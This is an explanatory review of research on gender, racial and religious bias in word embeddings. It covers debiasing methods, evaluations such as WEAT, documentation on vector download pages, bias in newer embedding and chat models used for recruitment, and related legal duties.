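A single line from one group to another can't represent three religions. Manzini and colleagues therefore replaced the pairs with larger sets, containing one word for each group. They subtracted each set's average from its members and kept several of the main directions in which the results varied. The rest of the procedure was the same. The table shows the effect on their Reddit vectors, measured as the average cosine distance between words for the groups and words from stereotypes, where 1 means no similarity:

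| | Original | Hard debiasing | Soft debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.623 | 0.700 | 0.747 |
| Race | 0.892 | 0.925 | 0.985 |
| Religion | 0.859 | 0.934 | 0.894 |

All the changes were statistically significant, but the figures for race and religion are hard to interpret. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak found that many neutral words were about as close to the religious words as the stereotypes were, so some of what the method removed may not have been bias.

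Manzini and colleagues also tested the hard-debiased vectors in programs that label words. The score for labelling parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, fell by about 1 point after debiasing for gender or race and by 3.5 points after debiasing for religion. Scores for finding names rose slightly. The researchers doubted that many of these changes were statistically significant. Their word lists came from American studies and may not suit other countries.

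### Training GloVe to keep gender apart

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, raised two objections to hard debiasing. If the classifier mistakes a gendered word for a neutral one, the next step wrongly strips out its gender. And some fields, such as medicine, need information about gender. They changed GloVe's training so that it would collect the gender information in the last number of each vector, where users could keep it or delete it. The new loss has three parts:

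J = J_G + 0.8 × J_D + 0.8 × J_E

J_G is the ordinary GloVe loss. J_D pushes apart the last numbers in the vectors for words such as "waiter" and "waitress". J_E adds up the squared gender component in the rest of the vector for all neutral words, so training pushes that component toward zero.

In vectors trained on Wikipedia, the average gender component of occupation words was 0.080 with ordinary GloVe, 0.052 with gender-neutral GloVe and 0.019 with hard-debiased GloVe. Gender-neutral GloVe was better at telling definitions from stereotypes, however. Zhao and colleagues tested this with questions that each contained four pairs of words, checking which pair best matched he–she in each set of vectors. The best match was the pair that differs by definition, such as waiter–waitress, 80.2 per cent of the time for ordinary GloVe, 84.1 per cent for hard-debiased GloVe and 97.7 per cent for gender-neutral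 GloVe. Most of those pairs had been used in training. On 40 questions with pairs that had not, ordinary GloVe scored 57.5 per cent, hard-debiased GloVe 25 per cent and gender-neutral GloVe 75 per cent.

Accuracy fell by about two points on two analogy tests, while scores on most word-similarity tests rose. With the last number deleted, the vectors narrowed the gap in pronoun resolution about as much as hard debiasing did. Zhao and colleagues wrote that the method could handle other attributes, but they tested it only on gender.

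It also can't repair an existing file, as *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (2020) points out. *Neutralizing Gender Bias in Word Embedding with Latent Disentanglement and Counterfactual Generation* (2020) describes training on a large corpus as difficult and expensive. Outsiders don't have the text used to train the Google News file.

### What Gonen and Goldberg found

Both methods use a word's position on the line from "he" to "she" to measure success. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) asked whether the methods had removed gender from the vectors entirely or only along that line. They tested the hard-debiased Google News vectors and gender-neutral GloVe, excluding words that are gendered by definition.

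The researchers first took the 500 words that leaned most strongly male before debiasing and the 500 that leaned most strongly female. A program given no gender labels sorted the 1,000 debiased vectors into two clusters, and the researchers checked how well these matched the original leanings.

Next they took the 5,000 most gendered words, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them, and used it to predict whether each of the other 4,000 had originally leaned male or female. Random guessing would be right half the time.

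| Vectors | Clusters match the original leaning | Classifier recovers the leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Google News, original | 99.9% | 98.25% |
| Google News, hard debiasing | 92.5% | 88.88% |
| GloVe, ordinary training | 100% | 98.65% |
| GloVe, gender-neutral training | 85.6% | 96.53% |

The gender associations of occupations also persisted. For each occupation, Gonen and Goldberg counted how many of its nearest neighbours had originally leaned male. The correlation between this count and the occupation's original leaning fell only from 0.747 to 0.606 after hard debiasing, and from 0.820 to 0.792 in GloVe. When they reran three WEAT tests with men's and women's names, the names' links with careers, mathematics and science were still statistically significant in both sets of vectors.

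Gender associations can survive debiasing because removing the gender direction hardly changes the similarity between two ordinary words. If "nurse" and "receptionist" have a cosine of 0.60, and each has a gender component of 0.30, their cosine is still 0.56 after neutralising and rescaling. They remain close to each other and to all the words that were near them before. This is the indirect bias that links "receptionist" with "softball". Gonen and Goldberg say that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but doesn't determine it.

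Their percentages probably overstate how much stereotype remains. The strongest male words included "rookie", "training camp" and "journeyman", which are all common in sports reports and would cluster together even if women played as much professional sport as men. Even so, a program trained on past hiring decisions can learn to prefer CVs with typically male words without ever using "he" or "she", and the debiased vectors would help it extend that preference to similar words that weren't in its training data.

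Manzini and colleagues ran the same kind of check on their own vectors and also found that clusters remained. Removing more directions weakened the clusters.

### Removing many directions

If one direction is too few, a program can look for the others. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method called iterative nullspace projection. A linear classifier, like Speer's for sentiment, uses a weighted sum of a vector's numbers, and its nullspace is the set of vectors for which that sum is zero. The method works as follows:

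1. Label words as male, female or neutral by their position on the he–she line.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the labels from the vectors.
3. Remove from every vector the part that the classifier relied on. For a single list of weights w, scaled to length 1, the new vector is x − (x · w)w.
4. Train another classifier on what is left, and repeat until no linear classifier can do better than guessing.

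The formula is the same as for neutralising a word, but the program learns each direction from thousands of words. A linear classifier could recover a word's gender leaning 54.4 per cent of the time after Ravfogel and colleagues removed ten learned directions from GloVe vectors, compared with 80.7 per cent after they removed the directions of the ten standard pairs instead.

They ran 35 rounds in all:

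| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier recovers the leaning | 100% | 49.3% |
| Overlap between two clusters and the original leanings | 100% | 0.31% |
| Correlation between an occupation's leaning and its neighbours' | 0.852 | 0.734 |

The associations between names and careers, mathematics or science were no longer statistically significant, and the type of classifier that Gonen and Goldberg used did no better than chance. But a small neural network still recovered the leaning 85.0 per cent of the time, because the method removes only the information that a linear classifier can use.

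Most of the bias measured from words' neighbours also remained, although some of it may be harmless. Ravfogel and colleagues noted that "chemist" would still count as male if it were near other scientific words that had originally leaned male, and its meaning is a legitimate reason for it to be near them.

Agreement with human ratings of word similarity went up, on one test from 0.373 to 0.489, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why. But the vectors for first names lost much of what marks these words as first names, which could harm a program that has to recognise mentions of people. The nearest neighbour of "robert" changed from "richard" to "pattinson", and that of "sophia" from "anna" to "hagia".

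The drawback is clearer in a finished system. Ravfogel and colleagues applied the method to predicting people's occupations from their biographies, each represented by the sum of its fastText vectors. The typical gap between how well the system recognised men's and women's occupations fell from 18.4 to 8.9 points, but accuracy also fell, from 78.1 to 73.0 per cent.

Their test on race used a neural network's internal summaries of tweets, not a public file of word vectors. They deliberately skewed the data, so that in the most extreme case 80 per cent of the happy tweets were in African American English. In that case, the method cut the gap between the groups from 45 to 15 points, but accuracy in telling happy tweets from sad ones dropped from 84 to 67 per cent. With balanced data, accuracy fell by 1 point and the gap narrowed only from 19 to 16. They didn't test religion.

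Removing dozens of directions may be excessive. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one well-chosen projection blocks linear classifiers about as well as repeated projections and disturbs fewer of a word's neighbours, though repeated projections gave better WEAT scores. *Shielded Representations* (2023) uses neural networks to guide the projections, so it can target information that linear classifiers miss.

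### Swapping words in the corpus

The associations come from the text, so another option is to change the text before training. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, called their version counterfactual data augmentation. They copied the corpus, swapped the gendered words in the copy, and trained on both. If the original contains "the woman cleaned the kitchen", the copy contains "the man cleaned the kitchen", so cleaning appears equally often with "woman" and "man".

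Swapping gendered words balances both the number of pronouns and the words around them. Balancing only the number left men linked with careers in Google's GAP corpus. But swapping doubles the amount of text, and lists of word pairs take a lot of work to compile, as *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes.

Lu and colleagues left a gendered word unchanged if it referred to someone named in the text, to avoid calling Elizabeth a "king". Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *It's All in the Name* that this can strengthen the associations it is meant to remove. If a text calls Tom a powerful executive and then refers to him as "he", the gender-swapped copy keeps the "he", which strengthens the link between "he" and "executive".

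They swapped the gendered words in a randomly chosen half of the documents instead of copying the corpus. They also swapped first names, using 2,500 pairs matched by how common each name is and how strongly it is associated with one gender. Without this matching, a common name such as "James" might be swapped with a rare one such as "Sybil", and "Sybil" would then appear in the male contexts where "James" had been.

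The table shows WEAT effect sizes for Word2Vec vectors trained on Gigaword. An asterisk marks results with no significant association in the stereotyped direction:

| Treatment | Mathematics and arts | Science and arts | Careers and family |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.74 |
| Basic swapping | 0.67* | 1.05 | 1.79 |
| Swapping in half the documents, with names | −0.19* | 0.48* | 1.45 |
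| Hard debiasing with two gender directions | −0.73* | 0.30* | 1.15 |
| The same, also equalising the name pairs | 0.30* | 0.54* | 0.59* |

Hard debiasing with names weakened the career and family association the most. Swapping barely changed it, and on Wikipedia all three stereotypes remained significant after swapping. Judged by WEAT alone, changing the finished vectors looks like a better method than swapping.

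Swapping with names, however, was the only approach that reduced indirect bias, lowering the purity of the gender clusters by 49 per cent on average. Vectors from swapped text were also better at harmless analogies such as boy–girl and nephew–niece, which suggests that hard debiasing removes some gender information that it should keep. The new vectors remained useful for judging word similarity and classifying film reviews.

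Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested only gender. Swapping words would be harder for race or religion, because it needs pairs that can be swapped without producing nonsense, as "he" and "she" usually can. Swapping "church" and "mosque" often produces nonsense, since the sentences around them mention priests, imams and different holy days.

### Warmth and competence

Most of these methods need a separate list of words for every group. An alternative is to remove the qualities that stereotypes are about. According to the stereotype content model, a theory from social psychology, people judge groups mainly by warmth (how friendly they seem) and competence (how capable they seem). *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings* (Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) applied this idea to combinations of gender and race.

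They built more than 1,600 combined vectors from a list of gender words and a list of race words, either by adding the two vectors or by joining them end to end. (1, 2) and (3, 4) become (4, 6) or (1, 2, 3, 4). They found the direction for warmth from 15 pairs such as genuine–fake, and the direction for competence from 15 pairs such as able–unable. Then they compared three ways of reducing the bias:

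- subtraction takes the bias direction itself away from every vector
- linear projection removes each vector's component along that direction, like neutralising
- partial projection removes a controlled amount.

Two measures showed what happened to the vectors' quality. The Embedding Coherence Test ranks the groups by their similarity to words for warmth and competence, and calculates the correlation between the rankings before and after debiasing. The Embedding Quality Test is the share of analogies that the vectors complete correctly after debiasing. The table gives averages over the three methods:

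| Vectors | Coherence, gender only | Coherence, race only | Coherence, combined | Quality, gender only | Quality, race only | Quality, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 4.0% | 5.3% | 2.7% |
| GloVe | 0.957 | 0.969 | 0.999 | 23.7% | 19.0% | 11.1% |
| ConceptNet Numberbatch | 0.883 | 0.920 | 0.998 | 10.6% | 13.0% | 12.7% |

Kocadag and colleagues concluded that the approach extends to combined groups and largely preserves the vectors' structure. The coherence scores could also mean that part of the stereotype remains. A score of 1, which unchanged vectors would also get, means that the groups kept exactly the same order of similarity to words such as "friendly" and "intelligent", and that order is part of the stereotype.

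The study doesn't separately measure how much bias disappeared. It also doesn't give the analogy scores from before debiasing, so the low scores for Word2Vec could result from the method or from a hard test. The researchers paired the combined groups at random because choosing more than 1,600 meaningful contrasts by hand was impractical, and they acknowledged that they hadn't tested a downstream system. Warmth and competence may also mean different things in different cultures. The study shows that the method can run on combined groups without scrambling the vectors, but it doesn't show that the method makes the vectors fairer.

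### Change the vectors or the decision?

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues doubted that anyone should debias vectors. They called debiasing "fairness through blindness", because it changes a program's information about the world and not how the program uses it. They defined prejudice by its harm, which an algorithm can't identify from data alone, so they argued that an algorithm alone can't remove prejudice.

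What people count as prejudice also changes over time and differs between cultures. The researchers gave the example of an association that stigmatises mental illness more than physical illness, which they had also found in word vectors. It is an open question whether this is a prejudice and who should decide whether to correct it. They wrote that eliminating bias also eliminates information, and that eliminating prejudice takes more thought. The decision also depends on how the vectors will be used, since a link between an occupation and a gender can harm job applicants but help a historian who studies old job advertisements.

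Caliskan-Islam and colleagues based their alternative on human behaviour. People can have an implicit association and still follow a rule against acting on it, so a program could combine learned associations with explicit rules. At the time, Google Translate turned the genderless Turkish pronoun "o" into "he" for a doctor and "she" for a nurse. A rule that offers both translations would correct this without changing the vectors. They admitted that their approach had no straightforward algorithm and would take years of work with ethicists and cognitive scientists. In the meantime, they suggested choosing training text with as little prejudice as possible, so they didn't object to every change made before a program reaches a decision.

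Bolukbasi and colleagues considered the argument that people should debias society instead of word vectors. They replied that computer systems increasingly relied on the vectors, so debiased ones could help in a small way to reduce bias in society, and that machine learning should at least not amplify it. They accepted that the original associations could be useful statistics in some applications, but recommended erring on the side of neutrality.

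Caliskan-Islam and colleagues predicted that prejudice would return through related words after debiasing, and Gonen and Goldberg later found that it did. They also predicted that debiasing would necessarily harm accuracy, but standard tests show almost no loss from hard debiasing. Those tests contain few questions about gender, though, so they would miss much of the information that the method removes.

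Correcting a system's decisions worked better than changing the vectors in at least one direct comparison, which Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues ran on a German sentiment classifier. But developers have to repeat the correction for every system, and they usually need to know the gender or race of the people in their test data to check whether it worked. The publisher of a vector file can change the vectors once for everybody, but doesn't know whether the next user will be screening job applicants or studying old newspapers.

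## Do publishers warn users, and do newer vectors avoid the problem?

The project pages that offer the English Word2Vec, GloVe and fastText vectors don't mention social bias. ConceptNet, which publishes an alternative set called Numberbatch, does mention it. Newer embedding models don't reliably avoid the problem, because researchers have found gender and racial associations in several of them too.

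### What the download pages tell users

| Vectors | Information about the text | Notice of social bias | Other limits or advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec Google News | Part of a Google News dataset, about 100 billion words | None | Disclaimer that the project is released "for research purposes only", alongside an open-source licence |
| GloVe | Source and size of each corpus | None | Link to a report on the 2024 vectors |
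| fastText English vectors | Source and size of each corpus | None | None |
| ConceptNet Numberbatch | List of data sources | Yes | Link to an outside evaluation of bias |

Google's Word2Vec project dates from July 2013, three years before Bolukbasi and colleagues published their findings, so the lack of a bias notice is understandable. The disclaimer describes the project as released for research, but the project's Apache 2.0 licence also allows other uses. A third-party copy of Google's file on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, has a 16-line description that omits the disclaimer. The copy is also tagged "glove", the name of a different method.

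The GloVe page still had no bias notice a year after the Stanford group added new vectors to it in July 2025, so age doesn't explain the omission. Pennington and colleagues use "man" and "woman" on the page to explain how differences between vectors capture meaning. They also note that the vectors contain patterns that follow word frequency and probably have no linguistic origin. Both facts are important for measuring bias, but a newcomer would have no reason to connect them to it.

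The page for fastText's English vectors covers only the corpora, the file format, the licence and the paper to cite. Facebook also wrote a model card (a page describing a model and its limits) for a related program that identifies languages. A user's copy of the card on Hugging Face, *FastText Language Identification*, warns in a section on bias that the model can make biased predictions even if its training data is "fairly neutral". In the card's example, "ceo" has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with "man" and −0.09 with "woman".

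These numbers are poor evidence of a stereotype, because the card also gives "man" and "boy" a similarity of only 0.06, and any good set of English vectors would place those words close together. "Fairly neutral" is also not a good description of Common Crawl, one of the card's two listed sources, which includes pornography and abuse.

ConceptNet's page is much more open about bias. It warns that word embeddings tend to learn human stereotypes and prejudices, and says that Numberbatch has been less prejudiced than Word2Vec and GloVe since version 17.04. The outside evaluation it cites, by Sweeney and Najafian, supports this for nationality and religion. But the page also offers two versions from before 17.04, which lack the bias reduction.

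When ConceptNet announced version 19.08, which it recommends, it agreed with critics that debiasing by algorithm is not enough and told users to test their own systems' output for harmful effects. This is the most useful advice on any of these pages, because a lower bias score for the vectors doesn't guarantee a fairer system.

### Google's separate warning

Google did warn developers about bias in the Google News vectors, but on its developers' blog. The April post, *Text Embedding Models Contain Bias. Here's Why That Matters* (Packer, Halpern and colleagues, 2018), described WEAT results for Word2Vec, GloVe and three newer Google models, then showed how a developer could check a program before using it.

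Their example was an imaginary developer called Tia, who wants to classify film reviews as positive or negative but has few examples to learn from:

1. Train a simple classifier on 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, using ready-made embeddings as its input.
2. Take the 100 shortest reviews in the test set and add "reviewed by" and a name to the end of each.
3. Compare the average scores for European American and African American names, and for men's and women's names.
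4. Repeat with other embeddings, and with a classifier that uses none.

In the last step, results from a classifier trained on the same reviews without embeddings indicated that the sentiment attached to names came from the embeddings. The size of the effect depended on which embeddings Tia chose.

Packer and colleagues suggested several remedies, such as replacing every name with the same placeholder. Whether Tia needs one depends on how she uses the scores. A slight bias may not matter if she only wants to choose a film for the evening, but it would if she used the scores to set actors' pay.

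They also warned that a good WEAT score can be misleading. If a publisher trained a model to remove the negative associations of the 50 names in one test, the score would fall, but other names would probably still have negative associations.

### The 2024 GloVe vectors

The July 2025 report on the new GloVe vectors clearly improves the technical documentation. Carlson and colleagues gave the exact date of their Wikipedia copy (20 July 2024), the settings and the random seeds used in training. They tested the vectors on analogies, word similarity and finding names in text, and compared the old and new vocabularies. With 300 numbers per word, the new Wikipedia and Gigaword vectors scored 71.8 per cent on one standard set of analogies, against 71.7 per cent for the 2014 vectors.

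Their methods and results include no test for social bias. This is surprising because the new words they highlight include "antiracism", "microaggression" and "metoo". The accuracy figures are no substitute for such a test, since vectors with strong stereotypes can also do well on analogies.

Anyone with the files could run the ten standard WEAT tests. The easiest file to start with is the new Wikipedia and Gigaword one with 100 numbers per word, because *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* gives scores for its 2014 counterpart, with and without a correction for the geometry of the vectors. Using the same word lists and correction would show whether, for example, the link between men and careers has changed since the 2014 file, where the corrected d was 1.63.

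However, the ten tests would miss much. They cover gender, African American and European American names, age and illness, but not religion, and none contains the new words "nonbinary", "latinx" or "transwoman". Researchers would need new word lists for those groups. They would also need to check how often each word occurs, because the vocabulary includes words that occur as few as 20 times, and vectors for such rare words are unreliable.

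The old associations probably remain, because about three quarters of the text in the new Wikipedia and Gigaword corpus is news from 2010 or earlier.

### Do newer embedding models help?

Many newer models turn a whole sentence or document into one vector. One of the models in Google's 2018 post, the Universal Sentence Encoder, works this way. Packer and colleagues used it to imagine a messaging app that suggests replies. If someone asks "Will the plumber be there today?", the app compares the vector for the question with the vectors for "Yes, he will" and "Yes, she will". The bias score for an occupation is:

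bias = Σ [cos(question, "she" reply) − cos(question, "he" reply)], summed over all the questions about that occupation

A positive score means the app would tend to suggest "she". Across 200 occupations, the model leaned towards "she" for some and "he" for others, often for words that, unlike "waitress", don't specify a gender. The app's designer could offer both replies, which would solve the problem for the user without changing the model.

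*Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* compares the two static files with five later models. Three are contextual models from 2018 and 2019. The other two use SimCSE, a training method that brings two encodings of the same sentence together and pushes different sentences apart. The table shows some of the effect sizes, before and after the geometric correction:

| Test | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
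| Instruments and weapons | GPT-2 | −0.87 | 1.05 |
| Men with careers, women with family | SimCSE-RoBERTa | 1.61 | 0.99 |
| Men with mathematics, women with the arts | GPT-2 | −0.58 | 0.69 |
| Men with mathematics, women with the arts | SimCSE-BERT | 0.47 | 1.18 |
| Men with science, women with the arts | BERT | 0.48 | 1.15 |
| European American and African American names, second test | SimCSE-RoBERTa | 0.86 | 1.07 |

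Before the correction, GPT-2 implausibly seemed to associate weapons with pleasant words. Its vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.997 between random pairs, so the raw scores meant very little. A developer who relied on them could have concluded that GPT-2 was free of the usual stereotype about mathematics.

The link between old people's names and unpleasant words was also strong in BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. In each model, the effect size d was above 1 and significant after the correction.

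### Job advertisements in Gemma and Qwen3

In September 2026, Kitahara and Yamaguchi, two researchers at the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, ran WEAT on embedding models from the Gemma and Qwen3 families. The test, reported in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs Applied to Recruitment*, used 40 invented job advertisements. Twenty were "agentic", with titles such as "Regional Director" and words such as "competitive", and 20 were "communal", with titles such as "Patient Care Coordinator" and words such as "supportive".

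The attribute words were eight male and eight female terms, such as "he" and "daughter". In every test, the agentic advertisements were closer to the male terms than the communal ones were. Effect sizes ranged from 1.01 to 1.45, and the p-values were 0.0015 or lower.

GloVe's d of 1.81 for careers and family doesn't show that it is more biased than Gemma or Qwen3, because the scores come from very different tests. GloVe's test compares people's names with words for careers and family, while the Gemma and Qwen3 tests compare entire job titles or descriptions with gendered words. Kitahara and Yamaguchi also wrote the job advertisements to contain words from published lists of masculine and feminine job language, so a clear separation was likely.

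The length of the texts can also change d. Suppose that the average scores of two sets of words differ by 0.02, and the words within each set have a standard deviation of 0.04. Then d is 0.02 / √(0.01² + 0.04²), or about 0.49. If each item were instead the average of 25 unrelated words of this kind, the standard deviation within each set would shrink to 0.008 and d would rise to about 1.56, even though the set averages would still differ by 0.02. Real advertisements don't behave so simply. In the Gemma model, the titles scored higher (1.42) than the full descriptions (1.01).

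A fair comparison would require running the original word lists on Gemma and Qwen3, or averaging the GloVe vectors of the words in the 40 advertisements. The scores would still need a correction for differences in geometry.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi also asked six chat models to act as recruiters and rate how well each job suited a candidate, from 1 to 10. The candidates' qualifications were identical:

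| Candidate | Agentic advertisement | Communal advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 6.72 | 7.53 |
| Man | 6.85 | 7.11 |

The difference between the two kinds of advertisement was significant for women but not for men. The researchers described this as a penalty for women, but women scored only 0.13 below men on the agentic advertisements and 0.42 above them on the communal ones.

When the chat models were given only the job titles, the wording made no significant difference to either gender, yet the titles had WEAT scores above 1.4 in both embedding models. The results don't contradict each other, because the embedding models were different from the chat models that acted as recruiters, but they are another reason not to predict a system's behaviour from WEAT.

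A 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan, which Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite, provides stronger evidence about newer embeddings. It tested how embeddings retrieve résumés, a task much closer to real recruitment. The system favoured names associated with white people in 85 per cent of comparisons, and Black men were at the greatest disadvantage.

### What useful documentation would contain

A short notice beside each download would help users more than a general statement that embeddings can be biased. For the 840-billion-token GloVe file, it could contain:

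| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Common Crawl web pages, including pornography and abuse |
| Date of the text | When Common Crawl collected the pages, which the download list doesn't give |
| Tests | WEAT scores, the word lists behind them, and results for harmless words such as flowers and insects |
| Groups covered | Women and men, African American and European American names, young and old names; a list of groups not tested, such as Hindus |
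| Unsuitable uses | Ranking job applicants or judging customers' messages without testing the finished system |

The date of the training text needs its own entry because a file's release date can make its contents seem newer than they are. Listing the groups not tested would stop users from treating a missing result as a good one. ConceptNet already provides something similar for languages, with the vocabulary size for each one and a note that widely spoken non-European languages are under-represented.

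Many people load the vectors with a line of code or from someone else's copy and never see the original page, so they would miss a warning posted there. Including the warning in the download would reach more of them.

### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act treats systems for recruiting or selecting people as high-risk. Kitahara and Yamaguchi explain that providers of these systems must document how they manage risks, govern their data, provide transparency and allow for human oversight. The data-governance duties include examining datasets for bias. The Act's duties take effect in stages, so providers need to check the current timetable for their kind of system.

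These duties depend on what a system is for. A program that uses GloVe to rank job applicants could be a high-risk system, but a historian's study of old newspapers doesn't become one by using the same file. It is less clear whether a provider would also have to examine the text the vectors were trained on. An outside company couldn't do this for the Google News file, because Google has never listed the articles behind it.

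Human oversight may not correct a biased system either. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with help from a simulated AI whose recommendations were racially biased. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the recommendations up to 90 per cent of the time.

Under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule", a selection rate for a protected group that is less than 80 per cent of the majority group's rate is initial evidence of adverse impact. The employer then has to show that the selection method is related to the job. De-Arteaga and colleagues' simplest classifier recognised female surgeons at 77 per cent of the rate for male surgeons, so an employer who selected candidates at those rates would fall below the threshold. That classifier used no word vectors, so even a perfect bias report on a vector file would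 not have revealed the problem.
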